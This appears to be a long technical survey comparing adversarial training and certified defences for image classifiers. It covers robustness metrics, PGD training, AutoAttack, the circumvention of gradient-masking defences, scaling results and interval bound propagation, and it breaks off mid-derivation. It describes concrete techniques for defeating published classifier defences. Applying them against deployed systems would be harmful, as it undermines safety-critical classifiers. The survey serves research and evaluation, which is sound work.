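# Adversarial training and certified defences for neural networks: how they compare, and how worst-case guarantees differ from failure probabilities

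## Three measures of robustness inside one ball of inputs

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in pixel values and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier can do well on ordinary photographs and still fail on an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered, often too faintly for a person to notice, to cause a mistake. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph by altering each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

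Adversarial training exposes the network to altered inputs while it learns. Certified defences provide a proof that no alteration below a given size changes the label. Other work estimates how often a random alteration does harm, instead of determining whether a harmful one exists. The resulting percentages are not interchangeable, since the same network can score above 97% on one measure and zero on another.

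### The ball and its worst point

Researchers usually define "slightly" with an epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of a given input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to Euclidean distance, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, and often set ε to eight steps, or 8/255. The ℓ∞ ball is then a box in 3,072 dimensions whose corners lie at a Euclidean distance of about 1.74 from the centre, or about 55 times ε.

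Real attackers can make changes that fall outside the ball, such as rotating an image or putting a patch on a road sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the ball model "highly limited" for that reason, but they defend it because a network that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that a proof needs a formal definition of which inputs count as similar, and nobody has formally defined "looks the same to a person".

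Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of a robust classifier as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input with label y, δ is the change to x, θ is the network's weights, and the loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the loss at the worst point of the ball, which is the point an attacker looks for. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. If the loss at the worst point is small enough, no method of attack can succeed inside the ball.

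For a neural network, the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Finding the highest one for certain is usually infeasible, so in practice people bound the inner maximum. An attack such as PGD, which repeatedly steps uphill on the loss and projects back into the ball, returns one point. The loss there cannot exceed the maximum, so it is a lower bound. A certificate gives an upper bound, a number calculated from the network's weights that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the ball. Adversarial training minimises the lower bound, while certified training minimises a computed upper bound or something close to it.

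The same logic puts three accuracy figures in order. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point of their ball. Attacked accuracy is the share on which a given attack finds no error, and certified accuracy is the share for which a sound method proves that there is none. Hence

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

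If a verifier (a program that tries to prove there are no errors) succeeds on 40 of 100 test images and an attack finds errors on 35, the other 25 are undecided, and the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%.

Either bound can be poor. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that attacked accuracy can only overestimate robustness, whereas an ordinary test score can err in either direction. They tested PixelDefend, a defence that kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation. A stronger attack reduced this to below 10%, so the true worst-case accuracy was also below 10%.

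Certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness. A sound certifier never certifies an input that has an error in its ball, but an incomplete one may fail to certify an input that has none. Complete verifiers avoid this but require more computation. Mangal and colleagues note that deciding every case exactly is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. As of 2021, leading verifiers could take up to five minutes per image on a small adversarially trained network, and even then decided at most about 80% of the images.

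Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object that the gap between the two bounds is often too wide for either to reveal much about true robustness. They also warn that attacked accuracy may rank networks wrongly, because adversarially trained networks are tested with the same kind of attack they were trained on. Both objections are fair, but they apply more to particular attacks and certifiers than to the ordering itself. When the bounds are close together, they confine true robustness to a narrow range.

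### How much of the ball is bad

True robust accuracy turns on whether a single bad point exists. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, thought this too coarse for many uses. Their example is a network that recognises objects in the path of a self-driving car. Perfect robustness is almost certainly unattainable there, and verification probably infeasible at the necessary size, yet the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to sell. They proposed measuring the failure probability instead:

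$$p_{\text{fail}}(x) \;=\; \Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big]$$

where f(x+δ) is the network's label for the altered input and r is a stated distribution of perturbations, for instance uniform over the ball. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, and others report one minus this number under the name "probabilistic robustness".

Average-case robustness measures how much of an input's neighbourhood a model labels correctly. In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) compare an input with correct labels on 99% of its neighbourhood to one with correct labels on 1%. Both fail a worst-case test, although a random perturbation would rarely cause an error for the first input and would almost always cause one for the second.

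*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) turns failure probability into a score for a whole test set. This score, probabilistic accuracy, is the share of test inputs whose failure probability is at most a fixed tolerance ρ, say 1%. It is never lower than true robust accuracy, because an input with no misclassified point in its ball passes at any tolerance.

Setting ρ to zero almost recovers the worst-case requirement, but Robey and colleagues note that bad points can still exist if the set of them has no volume and so has probability zero. For a network whose outputs vary continuously, this matters only where a wrong class exactly ties with the right one. If a wrong class scores strictly higher than the right one somewhere in the ball, it also does so in a small region around that point, and that region has some volume, though possibly an extremely small one.

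Mu and Lim dislike the tolerance ρ for a different reason, which is that someone has to choose and justify it. A statistical guarantee also needs a second parameter for the chance that the test is wrong, because no finite sample can settle whether a failure probability is below ρ.

### A linear score with 3,072 weights

A classifier simple enough to solve by hand gives an idea of how much "a bad point exists" and "much of the ball is bad" can differ. It adds up the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, each with a weight of 1, and adds a constant. The label is right if the total is positive and wrong otherwise. The total on the clean image is called its margin. For simplicity, we ignore the fact that pixels cannot go darker than black or brighter than white.

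The worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball lowers every value by the full 8/255, so the total drops by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96.4. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this kind of sum. Each change is tiny, but all of them shift the total in the same direction, so the effect grows in proportion to the number of pixels for a fixed ε.

Now draw the perturbation at random, each value independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. Every value has mean zero and variance ε²/3, and variances of independent quantities add. The shift in the total therefore has a standard deviation of

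$$\epsilon\sqrt{3072/3} \;=\; 32\,\epsilon \;\approx\; 1.0.$$

Most of the pushes cancel. The worst case is 96 standard deviations from the average one.

If the margin is 5, an attacker needs to lower each value by 5/3,072, or about 0.4 of a grey level, which is about a twentieth of what the ball allows. Real image files store whole levels, so the attacker would instead lower 1,275 of the 3,072 values by one level each. For a random perturbation from the same 8/255 ball to cause an error, its sum has to fall about five standard deviations below the mean. The sum of so many independent terms is very nearly normal, which Han and colleagues prove for a broad class of noise in high dimensions, and the normal distribution puts the failure probability at about 3 in 10 million. Random testing would therefore take around three million draws, on average, to find the first error.

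With a margin of 48.2, half the worst-case drop, the normal approximation is no longer trustworthy so far out in the tail. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities can stray from its mean, takes over. For a drop of at least t it gives

$$\Pr[\text{drop}\ge t] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2\cdot 3072\,\epsilon^2}\right),$$

and putting in half of 3,072ε for t leaves exp(−3072/8) = exp(−384), roughly 1 in 10¹⁶⁷. No amount of sampling would ever turn up a failure. The attack still succeeds, by moving every pixel four grey levels out of the eight it may use.

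By the same arithmetic, this classifier needs a margin of about 2.3 to fail on at most 1% of random perturbations, about 7.1 to fail on at most one in a trillion, and more than 96.4 to be safe at every point of the ball. Most of that last margin is needed only to rule out the remaining one-in-a-trillion failures. Robey and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers, with two bell-shaped classes of data and an ℓ2 ball. As the dimension grows, the loss of performance from requiring robustness shrinks towards zero for any fixed positive tolerance, but does not shrink at zero tolerance.

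The evidence suggests that the example carries over to neural networks, even though they are not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that for linear classifiers in d dimensions, random noise must typically be about √d times larger in Euclidean length than the worst-case perturbation before it changes the label. They extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface between one label and another, curves only slightly, and found that it predicted the behaviour of deep networks well. They also studied attackers who can search only within a randomly chosen subspace. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as large as the worst-case one.

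Measurements on a real network show the same split. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, includes results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. Among the images it initially classified correctly, the network kept the right label on 97.64% of uniform random perturbations with ε = 0.03. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, its accuracy was 0%.

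Training on noise does not close this gap. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as a control for adversarial training. Two networks trained on noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for a network with neither kind of training and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples. Random noise is, on average, at right angles to the damaging direction, so few of the noisy training examples are hard.

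Researchers disagree somewhat about how much dimension explains. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary lies close to the data, not because many small changes add up, and finds them even for images with only two free dimensions. The worked example is compatible with both views, since dimension sets the ratio between the worst perturbation and a typical one, while the margin determines whether the worst one is enough to change the classification. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in systematic experiments that adversarial examples get easier to construct as the dimension rises. They leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the architecture of the networks.

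### Two averages

Every accuracy figure is an average over test inputs, whereas failure probability is an average over perturbations of one input. The two are easy to confuse because some published scores combine both averages. For example, a hypothetical network A fails everywhere in the ball for 10% of test inputs and nowhere for the other 90%, while a hypothetical network B fails on 10% of the ball around every test input.

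| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over test inputs and perturbations | 90% | 90% |
| True robust accuracy | 90% | 0% |
| Probabilistic accuracy, ρ = 1% | 90% | 0% |
| Probabilistic accuracy, ρ = 10% | 90% | 100% |

*How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) treats the second row as a defect of worst-case scoring, which favours defences that protect some inputs completely over defences that protect all of them partly. A method that removed most, but not all, of the bad points around every image would get no credit. That may be the right score if an attacker can search the ball for the points that remain.

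The average over test inputs also depends on which inputs are included. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues compute probabilistic accuracy only over images that the network gets right before any perturbation, but attacked accuracy over all images. Their adversarially trained ResNet-18 has a probabilistic accuracy of 98.01% at ρ = 1%. Robey and colleagues count all test images and report 82.32% for a network trained with the same method. The two results are close when both count all test images, because the PRBench network has a clean accuracy (the share of unperturbed images it gets right) of 83.83%, and 98.01% of that is 82.2%.

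### Adversaries and chance

The rarity of a bad point is little protection against an attacker who is looking for it. In the linear example, the failure has probability below exp(−384), but an attacker can find it in one step by reading its direction from the weights. Certified accuracy is the right measure for this situation. Mangal and colleagues show that no attack confined to the ball, including one not yet invented, can push expected accuracy below certified accuracy, as long as the true label is constant within each ball and differently labelled inputs lie at least 2ε apart. Attacked accuracy is evidence only about the attacks that someone has tried.

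Even certified accuracy is an average over test inputs, and an attacker may be able to choose which input to alter. If certified accuracy is 60%, the obvious choice is an input from the other 40%. Mangal and colleagues describe a remedy for deployed systems, which is to run the certifier on each incoming input and decline to answer, or call in a person, when the proof fails.

Sensor noise and transmission errors arise at random, not from a search for the worst input, so a worst-case score of zero may reveal almost nothing about how often the system will fail. Failure probability is more useful here, but estimating it takes care when failures are rare. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. They therefore see a reason to use attacks even where no attacker exists, because if a strong adversary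 cannot make the system fail, unforeseen randomness is unlikely to.

A failure probability also holds only for the distribution it was computed for. The linear classifier with a margin of 5 fails on 3 in 10 million uniform perturbations. If each pixel instead moves by exactly +8 or −8 grey levels at random, the standard deviation rises to 1.74 and the failure probability to about 2 in 1,000. If the whole image gets darker or brighter by one random amount of up to eight levels, as it might when the light changes, the effects of the pixel changes don't cancel and the classifier fails 47% of the time. All three distributions lie in the same ball, so a certificate for that ball would cover them all.

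## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the attacks that test it

Most adversarial training today is a variation on the method of Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD on every training image and trained the network on the result instead of the original. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this method first gave about 46% accuracy under attack, and the best figure has since risen to almost 74%. Many rival defences of the same period turned out to have almost no robustness.

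### One step of training

With a limit of eight grey levels, each training image goes through the following steps:

1. Shift every pixel value by a random amount of up to eight levels, so that the search starts at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. This gives the direction in which a small change to each value would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient, and move each value two levels in that direction.
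4. Project back into the ball by clipping any value that is now more than eight levels from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image has had seven moves.
6. Compute the gradient of the loss at the final image with respect to the network's weights, and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to the formula

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

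where α is the step size and Π is the clipping. Discarding the size of the gradient suits an ℓ∞ ball, where the worst perturbation of a linear score uses the full ε on every pixel value, however small its weight. Seven moves of two levels add up to 14, so most values can reach either side of the box from wherever they start.

Step 6 treats the altered image as fixed, although a change in the weights would also change which image is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies treating the image as fixed if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network attacked with PGD. Mądry and colleagues used the resulting gradients anyway and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

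They also checked how well PGD searched the ball by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss. The experiment could not rule out an isolated peak that all the runs had missed.

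Networks trained on adversarial examples made with a single large signed gradient step overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that step produces, and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned to give every image the same label. Mądry and colleagues therefore used a network ten times wider than the standard one for their main CIFAR-10 result.

Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so the method takes a lot of computation. Researchers now commonly use ten steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

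### How the first result held up

The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack used in its training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version, which they gave as 46% in their main result.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) then attacked the method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and reduced its accuracy to 47%, a slightly smaller drop than Mądry and colleagues had achieved themselves. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, the 2018 network has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, about six points below the 50.0% measured with the training attack. True robust accuracy could be lower still, but the network is much too large for complete verifiers to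 check. Direct comparisons with certified training use small networks for the same reason.

### Gradient masking

A six-point drop is small by the standards of this field. PGD works only if the gradient points towards higher loss, and a defence can make the gradient useless without removing any misclassified inputs. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, a defence might round each pixel value to one of a few levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Accuracy under attack is high, even though the ball may contain as many misclassified inputs as before.

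Athalye and colleagues found three ways in which defences caused it, and a way around each:

- Some defences use an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward pass, but computes the gradient as if the operation were a smooth function close to it. For a filter whose output looks much like its input, the attacker can simply pretend that the filter does nothing.
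- Randomised defences change the input or the network on each run, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
- Some defences put the image through a long loop of computation, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the search no longer has to go through the loop.

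They tried these attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who can read the weights, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks reduced six of the seven to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the other, on MNIST, to 55%. (Some of the six had been combined with adversarial training, but the figures here are for the defences without it.) The two defences that did not rely on masking were PGD training and a related method that takes less computation. The related method kept 15% accuracy at about half the usual ε.

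Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that an attack is failing even though the network is vulnerable. In a sound test, an attacker who can read the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot. Many small steps should beat one large step, and random sampling should not find errors that a gradient attack misses. With no limit on the perturbation, any attack should succeed every time, since it could turn the image into something else. PGD training passed these checks. For example, the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64.2% accuracy when the seven-step attack used gradients from a separately trained copy, compared with 50.0% when it used the network's own.

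After this, researchers proposing new defences were expected to try adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen more published defences, even though the researchers who proposed them had all attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

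PGD training probably withstood attacks because it trains the network against a fairly strong search for adversarial examples at every step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but notes that this robustness does not transfer to other kinds of attack.

### AutoAttack and what it misses

A fixed test can catch many careless evaluations, even without a complete adaptive attack. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed one, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It combines two improved versions of PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Its settings are the same for every network, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly.

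The improved PGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if progress has stalled. After halving, it resumes from the best point so far. Its two versions use different loss functions.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein found that some attacks failed badly on particular networks, but at least one of the four always worked well. Combining attacks helps even when they are equally strong. If two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same, together they succeed on 50.

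The choice of attack can change how much a new method seems to help. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave an adversarially trained ResNet-18 a component that rescales its internal signals. Accuracy rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. In the same comparison, two older components raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under AutoAttack.

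RobustBench reports AutoAttack results but ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. For eleven of the adversarially trained networks on its CIFAR-10 list, the developers' own evaluation combined AutoAttack with another attack. The added attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.13 points, which suggests that AutoAttack is close to the best available attack on networks of this kind.

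It is less reliable when someone adds an unusual component to such a network. Three entries can be compared directly with the network they started from. MeanSparse suppresses small deviations of internal features from their average. A neural ODE is a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation.

| Component and original network | Original, strongest known attack | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest known attack |
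|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top network of Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE on a 2021 WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component raised the AutoAttack score, but an attack adapted to the component then brought the accuracy below that of the original network. For MeanSparse, the adapted attack used the smooth-gradient trick of Athalye and colleagues. For the neural ODE, adding adversarial examples made on the original network was enough. The published evidence therefore gives no reason to think that these components improve worst-case robustness.

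### Larger networks and generated images

The increase from 44% to almost 74% came largely from bigger networks and more data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a generative model can produce millions of new ones in the same style. RobustBench has several entries for one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters:

| Year of entry | Generated images | Accuracy under strongest known attack |
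|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 1 million | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million, from a better generator | 70.69% |

Training recipes also changed between entries, so data does not explain all of the rise. Network size also matters. Of three networks from the same 2021 paper, each trained with 100 million generated images, the 18-layer network scored 58.50%, the mid-sized WideResNet 63.38% and the WideResNet-70-16 66.10%. Generated images have since helped certified methods too.

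Bartoldson and colleagues studied these effects systematically. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, using seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which for perfect generated images takes the form

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Here α is an exponent, not the step size of PGD. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. Worse images raise both E and the data term. With good images, the most efficient use of extra compute was to increase the network and the dataset at roughly similar rates, whereas with poor images it was better to spend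 more of it on the network.

The fit showed that earlier record-holders had used compute inefficiently, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best result with 20% less compute. They then trained a larger network on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it topped RobustBench in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest network on the leaderboard in July still dated from 2024, so 73.71% appears to be the best result as of late 2026.

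More scaling looks unpromising. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data, and that reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations. That is several hundred million times what the record network needed, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. An extrapolation this long could be far off, and it assumes the training method stays the same. But scaling alone would be practical only if the estimate were too high by many orders of magnitude.

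Human performance also seems to level off near 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network, and estimated that around 10% of these images no longer fit their original label. For example, people disagreed with the label "horse" for one altered image. To reach perfect true robust accuracy, a network would therefore have to give some images labels that people reject. This weakens the ball model's assumption that small changes never alter the right answer, at least for images as small as those in CIFAR-10.

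### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report a network's clean accuracy without comparing it to that of an ordinary network. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench, 98 of them in the CIFAR-10 list at ε = 8/255. Those 98 had a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier's 99.50%. For the ten most robust networks, the gap was 5.85 points.

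Part of this gap comes from architecture, since the best ordinary classifiers are not the networks used for adversarial training. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, the mean gap was 7.59 points. For the 41 networks with an exact match, it was 7.92 points, almost the same as the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues' network lost in 2017. But the matched comparison may understate the loss of accuracy for recent adversarially trained networks, because many of them trained on millions of generated images and the ordinary baselines generally did not.

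A few percentage points of accuracy matter when error rates are this low. The best ordinary classifier misclassifies one unaltered image in 200, while the top network on RobustBench misclassifies about one in 16. The loss of accuracy is also larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the mean accuracy gap to similar architectures was 17.47 points.

The usual explanation is that a network needs a more complicated decision boundary to keep the whole ball around each image on the right side, and that such a boundary generalises less well to new images. Some of the loss may be avoidable. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified training images so close to the boundary that a perturbation of ε/10 could change their label. Training on weaker perturbations of these images improved clean accuracy and left robustness almost unchanged, while doing the same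 to the other images badly damaged robustness. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether adversarial training should give images near the boundary more weight or less, and this result supports giving them less.

### A randomised network that scores 76.63%

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that a network with no adversarial training had 76.63% accuracy under attack, higher than any network on RobustBench. They built it from units that act like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards a consistent state, which they hoped would damp small perturbations. Its clean accuracy was 86.81%, and training it took about 358 times less compute than training the record network from Bartoldson and colleagues.

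The two scores come from different tests. The oscillators start in random states, so Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised networks. It contains only the two improved forms of PGD and averages each gradient over several runs, here 20. They ran Square Attack separately, and accuracy under it was 81.81%. They took this as a good sign, because an attack that doesn't use gradients should do worse than one that does.

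In another test, however, Habibi and colleagues made adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50, and the oscillator network's accuracy on them fell to 70.59%. An attack made without access to the network's weights had therefore done better than one made with access, which is one of the warning signs listed by Athalye and colleagues. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the score further. Even without such attacks, the score to compare with 73.71% is at most about 70.6%.

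The network's true accuracy under attack could be much lower. The averaging adapts the attack to the randomness, but none of the tests targeted the oscillators. The ResNet-50 also has little in common with the network under attack, and adversarial examples from a more similar network might transfer better, as they did against the neural ODE on RobustBench. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version without the randomness, which scored 76.81% in the same kind of test, so randomness is probably not what makes the network hard to attack. The full four-part AutoAttack would be a natural next test for that version.

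## Interval bound propagation: training a network that can be verified

Even a careful attack can miss an image that the network misclassifies. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) ran PGD on a handwritten "eight" from MNIST with ε = 0.1, using 200 steps and ten restarts. The network correctly labelled the worst image that PGD found, but an exhaustive search of the same ε-ball found an image that it labelled "two".

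Certified training uses computed bounds instead of a search. The simplest way to compute them is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues turned into a practical training method.

### From a box of images to a box of scores

IBP replaces each pixel value and each neuron's output with an interval. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each pixel's interval runs from ε below its original value to ε above it. IBP then calculates each neuron's interval from the intervals in the previous layer, one layer at a time.

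A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds constants b. If μ lists the centres of the input intervals and r lists their radii (half their widths), the output intervals have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with all the minus signs removed. Signs make no difference to the radius because each input can move up or down, whichever pushes the sum further. For the linear score with 3,072 weights of 1, the rule gives a radius of 3,072ε, which is exactly the worst-case drop.

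Most image classifiers apply a ReLU after a linear layer. This function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Its output never falls when its input rises, so an interval from l to u becomes the interval from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0).

The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the highest one. IBP builds the worst-case logits from the lower end of the interval for the right class and the upper end for every other class. If the right class still has the highest logit, no input in the ball can change the label. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because there might be no single input that produces all of these values at once.

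Gowal and colleagues trained on the loss

$$L = \kappa\,\ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\hat z, y),$$

where z holds the logits of the clean image, ẑ the worst-case logits, and ℓ is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy grows when the right logit falls or another rises, so ℓ(ẑ, y) is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training. It then gradually lowers κ to 1/2 and raises ε to its target. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase in ε necessary.

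IBP takes little compute, since the bounds require about as much as two passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD. A certified method with tighter bounds took two minutes.

### How intervals lose information

Two linear layers are enough to make IBP inexact. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

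$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = z_1 + z_2.$$

IBP gives z₁ and z₂ the interval [−2, 2] each, and therefore y the interval [−4, 4]. The true range of y is [−2, 2], because x₂ cancels out of the sum and leaves y = 2x₁. For y to reach 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in z₁ and −1 in z₂ at the same time. IBP includes this impossible case because the separate intervals do not capture that both neurons depend on the same x₂.

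Multiplying the two layers together before computing bounds fixes this example. Gowal and colleagues do this at the end of the network, where they merge the last linear layer with the subtraction that compares two logits. Layers with a ReLU between them can't be merged this way. If y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), IBP gives an upper bound of 4, while the true maximum is still 2.

In a deep network the excess can grow with every layer, and on networks trained in other ways IBP usually proves very little. Training on the IBP loss changes the weights so that less is lost. Gowal and colleagues measured how much by checking their IBP-trained networks with an exact solver as well:

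| Dataset and ε | Certified accuracy, IBP | Certified accuracy, exact solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

The best earlier certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 21.78%. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) reports, after correspondence with Gowal and colleagues, that IBP's 32.04% required an additional PGD loss during training. The IBP loss alone gave 27.09%.

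IBP also scaled to a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255 it certified 6.13% of the images, compared with 0.1% for always guessing the same class. Its clean accuracy was 15.96%, far below the 48.48% of an adversarially trained network of the same design.

Tight bounds therefore do not imply a good classifier. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (Fan and Li, 2021) gives the extreme example of a ReLU network with only positive weights. All its neurons reach their upper limits at the same corner of the box, so IBP's limits are exact, but such a network can represent very little. *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a milder case, an IBP network trained for that paper. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its certified accuracy was 29.05% and its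 accuracy under PGD was 33.21%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within about four points. Its clean accuracy was 44.29%, about half that of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

### Replacing the box with straight lines

IBP is the loosest of a family of methods called convex relaxations. These enclose the values a network can take in a larger set with no dents or holes, over which a maximum is easier to compute. The methods differ mostly in how they handle *unstable* neurons, whose interval before the ReLU includes both negative and positive numbers. Stable neurons cause no difficulty because they either always output zero or always pass their input on unchanged.

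For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the graph of the ReLU is a bent line. IBP encloses it in a rectangle. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, used a method that amounts to enclosing it between two parallel lines:

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \lambda (z - l), \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u-l}.$$

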